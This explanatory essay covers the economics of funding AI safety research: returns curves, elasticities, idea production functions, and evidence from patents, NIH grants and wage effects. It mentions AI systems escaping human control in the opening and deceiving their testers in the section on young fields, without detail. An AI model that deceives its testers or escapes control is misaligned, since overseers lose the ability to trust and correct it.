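# What shape do the returns to AI safety research spending take?

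## What is a returns curve, and why does its shape matter?

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause catastrophic harm, for example by escaping human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it. A returns curve relates total spending on this research to its total result. The result can be research output, such as methods that developers can use, or a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which is what most funders ultimately want. Economists draw similar curves for factories and call them production functions. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on a forum for people interested in effective charity, proposes the name "impact function" for the charitable version.

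The shape of the curve has become a practical matter because funding for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the foundation's AI safety commitments at $168 million for 2024 and more than $1 billion for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

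Suppose a funder can raise the field's total spending tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion, and that the first billion cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 18 (both figures are invented). That result is consistent with very different returns on the next nine billion. If every dollar reduces the risk by the same amount, the risk falls to zero. If the gain grows with the square root of spending, the risk falls to 13.7 percent. If each doubling of spending removes half a percentage point, it falls only to 16.3 percent. If research can remove just 4 of the original 20 points, and each billion removes half of what is left of those 4, the risk ends at about 16 percent and the last five billion do almost nothing. Safety might also depend on one large programme. If that programme costs $8 billion, the new money may remove most of the remaining risk at once. It would achieve almost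 nothing if the programme costs $12 billion.

### Total, average and marginal returns

In the example, the total return on the first $1 billion is 2 percentage points, so the average return is 2 points per billion. The marginal return is the gain from the next dollar, which is the slope of the curve at the current level of spending. On the square-root curve, the slope at $1 billion is 1 point per billion, half the average. The elasticity is the marginal return divided by the average return. It measures the percentage change in the total return when spending rises by one percent, and here it is 0.5.

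A funder deciding on a small grant needs only the marginal return, but even an exact measurement of it would not settle what a tenfold increase in spending could do. In the case where research can remove only 4 points of risk, the slope at $1 billion is about 1.4 points per billion, which is steeper than the square-root curve at the same spending. Yet by $10 billion, research on the square-root curve would have removed more than 1.5 times as much risk.

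Diminishing returns means that the slope of a single field's returns curve falls as spending rises. A field with little money need not have a steeper slope than a field with a lot, because the two may have different returns curves. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this objection to the habit of preferring causes that others ignore.

Elasticity also affects how large a budget makes sense. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death to value avoiding a 1 percent risk at about $100,000 a person. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, writes that when the risk is near 1 percent, the best amount to spend per person is roughly $100,000 times the elasticity of risk with respect to spending. An elasticity of 0.01 would justify $1,000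 and an elasticity of 0.1 would justify $10,000, but nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

### Four links from money to safety

Spending on safety research lowers risk indirectly. It pays for people and compute, which produce knowledge. Developers may then adopt that knowledge, and adoption lowers the risk by some amount. Each of these steps has its own returns curve, and any one can flatten while the others stay steep.

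It is already hard to turn dollars into people working on AI safety. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its own growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from the same foundation, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the position stays vacant, that money usually goes unused for another year. A recruiter has reason to stress the shortage, and one reader replied by naming five organisations that could each do some good with an extra $10 million. The answer from the foundation's side was partly that there is a backlog, and partly that a group may be able to use more money productively and still fall below the return the foundation requires from its next dollar.

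Researchers mostly rely on assumptions about how research effort turns into knowledge. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. In this model, half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute assigned to safety research. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute therefore raises safety learning by only about a fifth.

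Adoption depends on people outside the research field. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, points out that technical and policy research lower risk only when others, such as governments, act on the results. Even an excellent method adds only knowledge, not safety, if no developer uses it. The last link, from adoption to risk, depends on how dangerous the systems are and on whether the adopted methods address the failures that would actually occur.

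When the links form a simple chain, the overall elasticity is the product of the four links' elasticities. With invented values of 0.8 for turning money into people and compute, 0.5 for turning those into knowledge, 0.7 for adoption and 0.5 for the effect on risk, the product is 0.14. One percent more money then buys 0.14 percent more risk reduction, even though no link has an elasticity below 0.5. If the values held as spending grew, a tenfold budget would raise the total reduction by only 38 percent. If developers ignore new findings altogether, the adoption elasticity is zero, and so is the product, however productive the researchers are.

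Real elasticities change along the curve, and money can enter the chain at more than one point. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled both features in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In their model, a funder buys research and influence over those who build AGI, which together make up "preparedness". The probability that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. New research grows with spending to the power 0.3, so doubling the money yields 1.23 times as much research. That exponent is a guess, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6, and Cook says some of the model's inputs got no more than five minutes' thought.

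The model's score is the probability of success, with later successes counting for somewhat less. The score is 0.092 with a starting fund of $400 million, 0.317 with $4 billion, and 0.668 with $40 billion. The second tenfold increase raises the score by more than the first (0.351 against 0.225), but by less than a sixth as much per extra dollar. So an S-shaped link near the end of the chain does not make the whole curve S-shaped in dollars, because the steeply diminishing returns earlier in the chain can outweigh it.

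### Six candidate shapes

Writers on the subject have proposed or assumed six main shapes for the whole curve or for parts of it.

| Shape | What a doubling of spending buys early | What a doubling buys late |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Twice the total gain | Twice the total gain, until no risk is left |
| Power-law (exponent below 1) | A fixed multiple of the total gain, such as 1.41 for a square root | The same multiple, at a higher cost per unit of gain |
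| Logarithmic | A fixed extra gain | The same extra gain, for far more money |
| Saturating exponential | Almost twice the total gain | Almost nothing more |
| S-shaped | More than twice the total gain | Little more |
| Threshold | Almost nothing, unless it crosses the threshold | Almost nothing, once spending is past the threshold |

Returns are unlikely to stay linear over a large range of spending, since risk cannot fall below zero. But a straight line approximates any smooth curve fairly well over a small range, so a donor with $50,000 can safely assume linear returns.

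Power-law and logarithmic returns both diminish, but at different speeds. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used both. The foundation assumed a power-law curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and on that curve doubling the spending lowers the marginal return by 23 percent. Its default for grantmaking in general was a logarithmic curve, on which doubling the spending halves the marginal return. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defends the logarithmic curve for fields that contain many unrelated problems of widely varying difficulty, but expects it to fail near the beginning and the end of a field, and AI safety may well be near its beginning.

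On a saturating exponential, each further dollar removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains. Jones combines this shape with a risk floor, the part of the risk that no amount of research removes. In practice, this curve is hard to tell apart from the logarithmic curve. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* observes that progress towards a fixed limit can look much like logarithmic progress over a substantial range of effort. A funder with data from the middle of the curve might not learn which shape it has until further spending has little effect.

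On S-shaped and threshold curves, unlike curves where returns diminish from the start, the first money spent achieves little or nothing. *A cause can be too neglected* explains why this happens with obscure animal-welfare problems such as the use of baitfish. The first people to work on one have no earlier knowledge to build on and must usually found a new organisation staffed entirely by beginners. Early spending goes on this set-up, which makes later spending more productive until the easy gains run out. With a threshold, the change is more abrupt. A campaign that wins 49 percent of a vote has generally achieved nothing, and the few extra votes needed to win are worth the whole outcome. On both kinds of curve, the value of one donor's gift depends on what other donors do, much more than it does when returns diminish from the start.

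### Three ways to measure lower risk

All of this assumes an agreed scale for the vertical axis, and there are at least three. The simplest is percentage points, where a fall from 20 to 18 percent is 2 points. The second uses the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole dangerous period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Progress on this scale is a proportional cut in H, such as halving it. The third is log-odds, which divides the chance of catastrophe by the chance of avoiding it and takes the logarithm of the result.

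Gan's results show how much the three measures can differ. The same safety policy and budget cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a dangerous scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. The reduction in percentage points is more than twice as large in the dangerous scenario, 24 against 11. The policy cuts the hazard by roughly half in both scenarios. It divides the odds of catastrophe by 2.9 in the dangerous scenario and by 2.0 in the milder one.

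The choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. If every extra billion dollars halves the cumulative hazard, starting from a 94 percent probability of catastrophe, successive billions bring the probability down to 75, 50, 29, 16 and 8 percent. Measured as proportional cuts in hazard, the returns are constant. Measured in percentage points, they are S-shaped, because the five billions lower the probability by about 19, 25, 21, 13 and 8 points. Measured in log-odds, they diminish from the first dollar, because the odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 5, then 3, then 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1.

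In Cook and Corlouer's model, too, each unit of preparedness adds a constant amount to the log-odds of success, so the probability of success follows an S-curve. One person who reports increasing returns and another who reports diminishing returns may therefore be describing the same research and the same risk. For a funder who wants to minimise expected deaths from a single catastrophe, percentage points are the natural scale, because expected deaths are proportional to the catastrophe's probability. By that measure, the second billion in the example is the best purchase of the five, and a funder who judged the field by its first billion would have undervalued the second.

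## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have spent decades on one link in the chain from money to safety, the link from research effort to new knowledge. They usually describe it with an equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the new knowledge added per unit of time. S is research effort, which can be measured as the number of researchers or as spending adjusted for wages. The constant θ sets the scale.

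The crowding exponent, λ, describes how the amount of new knowledge changes with the amount of research effort at a given time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. If λ is 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as much, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The stock exponent, φ, describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, for example when a new instrument speeds up later experiments. When φ is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones harder, because the easy ones have already been made. When φ is zero, a researcher adds the same amount regardless of how much is already known.

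Paul Romer's 1990 growth model set both exponents to 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of θ·S, so a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist who later estimated how much to spend on AI risk, pointed out that growth had not sped up even though the number of American researchers had risen enormously. Jones let φ fall below 1, in which case growth slows unless research effort keeps rising.

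### The evidence of falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested Romer's assumption on the whole American economy and on several narrower fields. The paper divided the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of researchers behind it. It called this ratio research productivity, which should stay constant if Romer was right. To count researchers, the paper divided research spending by the average income of male college graduates. This keeps higher wages from being counted as more research, and it gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

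| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | Up 14-fold | Down 5-fold |
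| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |

For the whole economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The 41-fold fall in research productivity is equivalent to halving every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for a factor of less than 2.

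The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth of 35 percent a year held for decades. But Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimate in the journal version of the paper that later doublings took more than 18 times as many researchers as those in the early 1970s. The figure depends on whose research is counted, and other ways of measuring the industry's effort give falls in research productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

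Crops show the same pattern, with more exceptions. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady pace, while research effort grew. But research productivity for cotton rose slightly if the count includes researchers working on pesticides and herbicides.

For cancer and heart disease, the paper measures progress by the years of life saved by lower mortality. Nobody has good figures for research spending by disease, so it counts scientific publications or clinical trials instead. Research productivity for all cancers fell almost 5-fold when measured per clinical trial, but only 1.2-fold per publication.

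Productivity in drug research has fallen less than in most of these fields. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while research effort has risen 9-fold. The 2019 online appendix by Bloom and colleagues estimates that productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, so that the overall fall was 5-fold by 2014. It also cites a possible explanation from other economists, that drug companies may increasingly repeat each other's failed research.

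Other researchers have found similar declines elsewhere. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a literature review from What's New Under the Sun, covers replications with German and Chinese firms. It also covers a thesis on machine learning, where progress on standard tests did not visibly speed up as the number of researchers rose tenfold. The review lists exceptions too, such as Germany's information services, where productivity growth per researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

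The case studies may measure the wrong output. Much crop research aims at cheaper pest control or drought resistance, and yields in a normal year do not reflect those gains. According to the review, this is a real problem but is unlikely to explain the trend. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share of that research that raises yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent.

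*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) objects that the method divides this year's growth by this year's researchers, although the benefits of agricultural research arrive over many years and the knowledge it produces loses value with age. That is a fair description of research, but a fixed delay or a constant rate of decay would not by itself produce the downward trend. Growth would still be flat while effort rose. The delay matters more to a funder who needs results by a certain date.

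### Two meanings of "harder"

Research productivity can fall for two reasons, and people often confuse them. Dividing the idea production function by both A and S gives

research productivity = θ · S^(λ−1) · A^(φ−1)

Productivity falls as more people work at the same time if λ is below 1, and as knowledge accumulates if φ is below 1. In most of these fields effort and knowledge rose together, so the trend alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

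For Moore's law, if λ is 1, crowding played no part and accumulated knowledge accounts for the whole 18-fold decline. If λ is 0.5, each accounts for a factor of about 4.2. If λ is 0, crowding accounts for the whole decline, and the extra researchers contributed nothing.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1. They argue that dividing by wages already adjusts for less able recruits, and that crowding should be milder when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year. They also note that economists do not agree on a better value. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that in many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming λ is zero. The problem is mostly with the data, since effort and output both tend to rise smoothly and are hard to measure.

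Funders need the two exponents for different decisions. Someone choosing between spending $2 billion this year and spending $1 billion in each of two years needs to know λ, which measures how much crowding more research into the same period reduces its returns. Someone asking what a dollar will buy in ten years, after others have done a decade of research, needs to know φ. A 41-fold decline in research productivity over 85 years doesn't show that doubling a field's budget today would be wasteful. Estimates of λ have to come from changes in funding that let researchers compare the effects of more and less money at the same date.

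### What permanently higher spending buys

A third quantity combines the two exponents: the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises if research effort is one percent higher at every date from now on. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate and knowledge grows at a steady rate g. The idea production function, divided by A, becomes

g = θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1)

Solving for A gives

A = (θ/g)^(1/(1−φ)) · S^(λ/(1−φ))

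If funders permanently double effort, the growth rate g rises at first. As long as φ is below 1, the larger stock of knowledge then slows growth until g returns to its old value. In the long run, g depends on how fast effort grows, not on its level, a result central to Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. With g unchanged, knowledge ends up higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)), so the long-run elasticity is λ/(1−φ).

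The elasticity λ/(1−φ) is fairly easy to estimate, unlike λ or φ alone, because it requires only the trends in knowledge and effort. If g is constant, S^λ and A^(1−φ) must grow at the same rate, so the elasticity equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of effort.

With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at 3.4 for the American economy and 0.2 for Moore's law, which makes the long-run elasticities 0.29 and 5. Permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise the economy's productivity by 23 percent and multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32. Other adjustments for wages, in the online appendix, lower 1 − φ to about 2.5 for the economy, which raises the elasticity to 0.4, and leave it at 0.2 for Moore's law.

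If λ is 1, about half of these gains arrive in the time research effort would have taken to double anyway. American research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles in 16 years. Productivity would be about 13 percent higher by then, and eventually 23 percent higher.

### The choice of unit

Chip research looks 17 times as responsive to effort as research in the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues conclude that semiconductors have the mildest diminishing returns of the cases they study, and that research productivity there fell so fast only because research effort grew so quickly. But the comparison equates a percentage rise in transistors with the same percentage rise in the output of a whole economy, and there is no basis for treating the two as equivalent.

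Even within the chip industry, the elasticity depends on the unit used to measure progress. If engineers measured how closely they pack transistors along a line, progress would run at about 17 percent a year and the elasticity would be 2.5, because the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size grows with the square of that figure. With the industry's total factor productivity, which the appendix uses, 1 − φ is 0.3 and the elasticity is about 3.3. Counting progress in doublings makes the same history a case of logarithmic returns, because each doubling of effort adds five doublings of density.

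Erdil and colleagues suggest measuring output in a unit for which exponential growth in effort eventually produces exponential growth in output. Sometimes that unit is the logarithm or the exponential of the figure people normally quote. This choice helps the equation fit, but a funder still has to decide which unit matters. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth for chips and crops, but numbers of drugs and years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line.

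A more basic objection is that constant exponential growth is the wrong standard. What's New Under the Sun illustrates this with cooks who invent one recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10 percent a year when there are 10 recipes, and by 1 percent when there are 100. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it has fallen tenfold, yet a new recipe takes no more work than before. In the idea production function, this is the case where φ is zero.

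The review gives two replies. The first is that, in growth models, researchers share in the general progress of the economy through better computers and instruments, so a constant number of them might well sustain exponential growth. The second is that people care about the rate of progress because they have come to expect it. Bloom and colleagues concede part of the point when they write that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

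The objection is strong for Moore's law, where φ is about 0.8. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold. Ideas therefore became far easier to find if we measure them by transistors added per researcher. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole, where φ is estimated at −2.4, because a negative φ means that each researcher adds less over time even in absolute terms.

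The right standard for AI safety depends on the task. If safety requires solving a fixed list of problems, the number solved per year matters, and a falling percentage growth rate is harmless. If the danger grows by a constant percentage as AI systems improve, research has to keep up with it, so the exponential standard applies.

### Patents as a direct count of ideas

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly, but growth also depends on competition, regulation and whether anyone uses a new invention. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to measure ideas separately from growth by counting patents. They matched census records of American firms to patents from 1977 to 2021, then studied how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

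Across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Among publicly traded firms, on which much earlier work relied, simple patent counts per dollar fell, but counts adjusted for quality rose. One such count includes only "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes a 2025 version of the study, firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977.

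Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given firm's patents vary with its research spending. In the late 1970s, one percent more spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48 percent more. These figures are correlations for individual firms. Both are well below 1, so patents rose less than in proportion to spending, even in a study that finds no long-run decline.

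The link between patents and growth also did not weaken over four decades. A firm whose stock of patents grew faster tended to see faster growth in sales per worker. The decline was in the growth that patents do not explain. Asterisk interprets this as markets becoming worse at turning inventions into productivity. It gives the example of better seeds that farmers never buy, which would look like failed research to anyone who measured only crop yields.

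The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. If λ is 1 and every patent adds the same amount to A, patents per researcher are proportional to A^φ and growth per researcher is proportional to A^(φ−1). For any φ between 0 and 1, patents per researcher therefore rise as knowledge accumulates, while growth per researcher falls. The findings really conflict only if φ is −2.4, the estimate for the whole economy. With that value and productivity growing by 1.5 percent a year, the absolute amount that each researcher adds should have dropped by about three-quarters in 40 years, but patents per research dollar went up.

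The strength of that evidence depends on whether a patent is a stable unit, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. Fort and colleagues try to remove such shifts from their elasticities by allowing for shocks common to all firms in each five-year period, but the simple ratio of patents to dollars has no such adjustment. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may matter more for growth. Asterisk reports that the average patent's value, judged by how share prices respond to it, has fallen. One explanation that Fort and colleagues offer for the weaker growth is that firms now gain less from each other's ideas. If so, ideas have become less useful to later researchers, which is close to what a low φ means.

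Fort and colleagues make it hard to argue that American firms invent less per dollar than they used to, but they don't refute the finding that each percentage point of growth takes far more research than before. The same could happen in AI safety, although its researchers mostly publish papers and seldom take out patents. The number of papers per dollar might hold steady or rise while each billion dollars lowers the risk by less than before.

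### What carries over to a young field

Research productivity falls in enough mature fields that AI safety funders should expect it to fall in theirs eventually. But the existing estimates do not transfer to AI safety. They describe industries with decades of records, and their long-run elasticities range from 0.29 to 5, depending partly on the unit.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas become easier to find before they become harder. Research productivity for cancer, for example, rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985 each published clinical trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one year in 2006. Obscure animal-welfare problems such as the use of baitfish may follow the same pattern, since early set-up work makes later work more productive. In the equation, φ would start high and decline as the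 field matures.

Early safety research can also reveal more problems than it solves. Finding a new way for an AI system to deceive its testers, for example, is a good return on the money in terms of knowledge, but it may not reduce risk at all until someone finds a remedy. A funder who judged the field only by risk reduction in those years would see a flat curve.

Even effort is hard to measure at this stage. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, narrow counts of researchers often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a low base. A count of full-time AI safety researchers would rise steeply, while one that included everyone whose machine learning work happened to help would rise more slowly. For the same record of progress, productivity would therefore appear to fall rapidly on the narrow count, but only mildly or not at all on the broad one.

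The uncertainty about φ matters even if λ is known. Suppose λ is 0.5 for AI safety, so that doubling the field's effort this year produces 41 percent more new knowledge this year. Keeping effort doubled would eventually multiply the stock of knowledge by almost 6 if φ is 0.8, the estimate for Moore's law, but would increase it by only 11 percent if φ is −2.4, the estimate for the American economy.

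## What happens when a research field gets more money?

The crowding exponent, λ, is usually hard to estimate because funders give most to the people and topics that already look promising, and those might have done well with less money. The most informative studies use cases where luck decided who got funded.

### Money that arrives by luck

This kind of luck occurs every year at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency for medical research. Committees of scientists score the grant applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. An application just above the cut-off is barely better than one just below it.

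*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses these cut-offs to find lucky research areas. Each area combines a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer with cell signalling. On average, half of an area's applications near the line should succeed. If more than half did, the area got a windfall, and a windfall in one year did not predict the area's funding in the years before or after.

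The study then counted later patents by private firms on related work, whether or not they cited NIH-funded research. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents. The average research area had about $41 million in funding and 25 such patents, so a quarter more money led to about 11 percent more patents, an elasticity of 0.44. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about zero to 0.9. At least half of the extra patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed them. The effect was about as strong for patents on drugs in late-stage trials or already on the market, so the extra money does not seem to have produced only trivial inventions.

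Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, followed individual applicants to the NIH between 1980 and 2000 and found much smaller effects. Winning a standard research grant led to about one more paper over the next five years, a gain of 7 percent. Postdoctoral fellowships also led to about one more paper, a 20 percent gain for these younger scientists.

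These results probably understate what a larger total budget would buy, because comparing winners and losers measures a grant's effect on its recipient, which can be far smaller than its effect on the field. Jacob and Lefgren point out that applicants who narrowly miss an NIH grant can look for money elsewhere. If they replace most of the grant, the comparison is between two groups with nearly equal funding. The replacement money may also come at the expense of a third researcher, whose lost papers aren't in the data.

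The same caution applies to studies that find no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* reports that Russian winners did not increase their output more than rejected applicants did.

*The impact of money on science* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2019) uses unexpected college football results as a source of chance variation in research funding. Football earns some American universities large sums through tickets, broadcasting and donations, and part of this money pays for research. To measure how well each team did relative to expectations, the study compared the votes it received from sportswriters before and after the season. A team that did one standard deviation better than expected raised its university's own spending on research support by 2.4 percent the next year. Federal grants, professors' salaries and spending on buildings did not change.

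A 1 percent increase in research support led to between 0.17 and 0.28 percent more articles, depending on which fields the study counted, and 1.22 percent more patent applications. The patent estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 2.4. Tabakovic and Wollmann treat this estimate as a sign of roughly constant returns. Returns may be this high partly because administrators give spare money to promising projects that are short of cash. If so, a funder who has already paid for those projects can't expect the same result again.

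The football estimates also leave out two effects. The number of professors and laboratories stayed fixed, so a university that expanded everything together should gain more than the estimates imply. An increase in a whole field's funding might gain less, because it could raise scientists' pay across the country or lead rival teams to work on the same problem, which a windfall at one university does not do.

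The estimated return also depends heavily on which papers a study counts. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) used payment records from 72 American campuses to identify everyone who worked in a laboratory, including technicians and students. An extra $100,000 from the NIH was followed by about 0.8 more papers by these people over three years, but only 0.12 more papers that acknowledged the laboratory's grants. For the average laboratory, which had $362,000 of NIH money and whose people published 27 papers a year, that is 28 percent more money and 3 percent more papers, an elasticity of about 0.11. The study gives the elasticity as 0.03, but that appears to be the percentage gain per $100,000. This evidence is weaker than the football results because luck did not decide the funding, and the NIH may have recognised laboratories that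 were about to do well anyway.

### What is the crowding exponent?

These studies all vary the funding of one recipient or one area, whereas λ describes a whole field. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combines published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which averages the results of many studies and tests which features of a study go with higher or lower values. The average estimate is about 0.2, which means that doubling a field's research effort yields 15 percent more new knowledge per year, and a tenfold increase yields 58 percent more.

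The true value could be lower or higher. Sequeira and Neves find some evidence of publication bias, which usually inflates an average because clear positive results are easier to publish. But estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research effort by labour, and when they use instrumental variables, the technique the football study uses to isolate chance variation. In that study, an ordinary regression on the same universities gives an elasticity of about 0.05 for articles, several times lower than the instrumental-variable estimate, probably because errors in the spending data hide much of the effect.

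Values of λ between about 0.1 and 0.5 are easy to defend, given the meta-regression and the studies of windfalls. In that range, doubling effort raises the flow of new knowledge by 7 to 41 percent. Bloom and colleagues assumed a value of 1, which is far from the average, but they adjusted their measure of effort for wages, and many studies do not.

### Why money may not become research

That adjustment matters because salaries make up most research spending. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research spending significantly raises scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The number of scientists responds little to pay in the short run, so part of each budget increase goes to higher pay for people who would have done the research anyway. Goolsbee concludes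 that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

The share of new money lost to higher pay depends on how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay. Suppose that one percent higher pay attracts ε percent more researchers. Total payroll then rises by about 1 + ε percent, so one percent more payroll buys only about ε/(1 + ε) percent more researchers. If ε is 1, half of the increase pays for extra researchers and half goes to higher pay. If ε is very large, nearly all of it pays for extra researchers.

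*Defensive Hiring*, a study of American inventors from 1970 to 2019, suggests that the supply of researchers is much tighter than that. When the market value of patents in a field was one percent higher, only 0.14 percent more inventors applied for patents there. The response fell from 0.17 percent before 1995 to 0.07 percent after. With ε at 0.14, doubling a payroll would add 9 percent more researchers and raise their pay by 84 percent. This illustration is pessimistic, since the value of a patent is only a rough substitute for an inventor's pay, and higher pay may draw more students into a field over time.

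Higher pay also affects research that the funder does not support. Goolsbee notes that government money raises wages even at firms that receive none of it, so those firms can afford less research. In a small field, a foundation that hires a researcher away from a university gains a project, but the field gains only the difference in value between that project and the one the researcher left. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, compares two options for governments. Grants raise the demand for scientists immediately, while training raises their supply but takes years.

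AI safety could avoid some of this squeeze by recruiting from the much larger field of machine learning, but persuading established scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH set aside money for particular topics. The agency would have to offer about four times as much money to make a scientist move one standard deviation further from previous work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which puts the extra cost at $1 million a year.

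The move need not be large. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away, though it is still vaccine research in monkeys. Most machine learning researchers who turned to AI safety would keep many of their tools, but no one has measured how far apart the two fields are on this scale.

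Money also affects who applies much less than familiarity with the topic does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that having past work in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic affects a scientist's decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. But Myers also finds that the scientists who pursue these targeted grants appear to be more productive, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost. The findings describe scientists with established careers, who have much more to give up than a student choosing a first topic.

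### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-known case of fast growth in research funding began in 1998, when Congress set out to double the NIH budget in five years. The budget rose from less than $14 billion to about $27 billion in 2003, or about 15 percent a year. Universities built new laboratories and hired scientists who would need grants of their own. The rapid growth then stopped, and over the next five years the budget lost about a tenth of its purchasing power because research costs rose faster than it did.

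The number of applications kept rising and had nearly doubled by 2006. About three in ten succeeded at the start of the agency's budget doubling, compared with about two in ten by 2006.

Part of the squeeze arises because grants last several years. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, and a quarter of them expire each year, freeing $25 million. The budget then doubles over five years and stays at $200 million. In the fifth year, the funder can start new grants worth $66 million a year, using money from expiring grants and that year's budget increase. In the sixth year, the budget doesn't increase and expiring grants free only $42 million, so the money for new grants falls by 36 percent even though the total budget is unchanged. If the doubling took ten years instead, the drop would be about 22 percent.

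Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose NIH grants were interrupted by late renewals cut their spending by more than 20 percent in an average month over the two years around the delay, and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cuts fell on payments to employees. Staff who leave may take skills that the laboratory has to pay to replace when funding resumes.

The NIH doubling shows that the speed of growth affects what a given total buys. It does not provide a clean elasticity, because we can't observe what would have happened if the NIH had kept its old budget. A funder who expects a temporary surge can soften the fall by holding some money back or making longer grants during the surge.

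### Large grants and large fields

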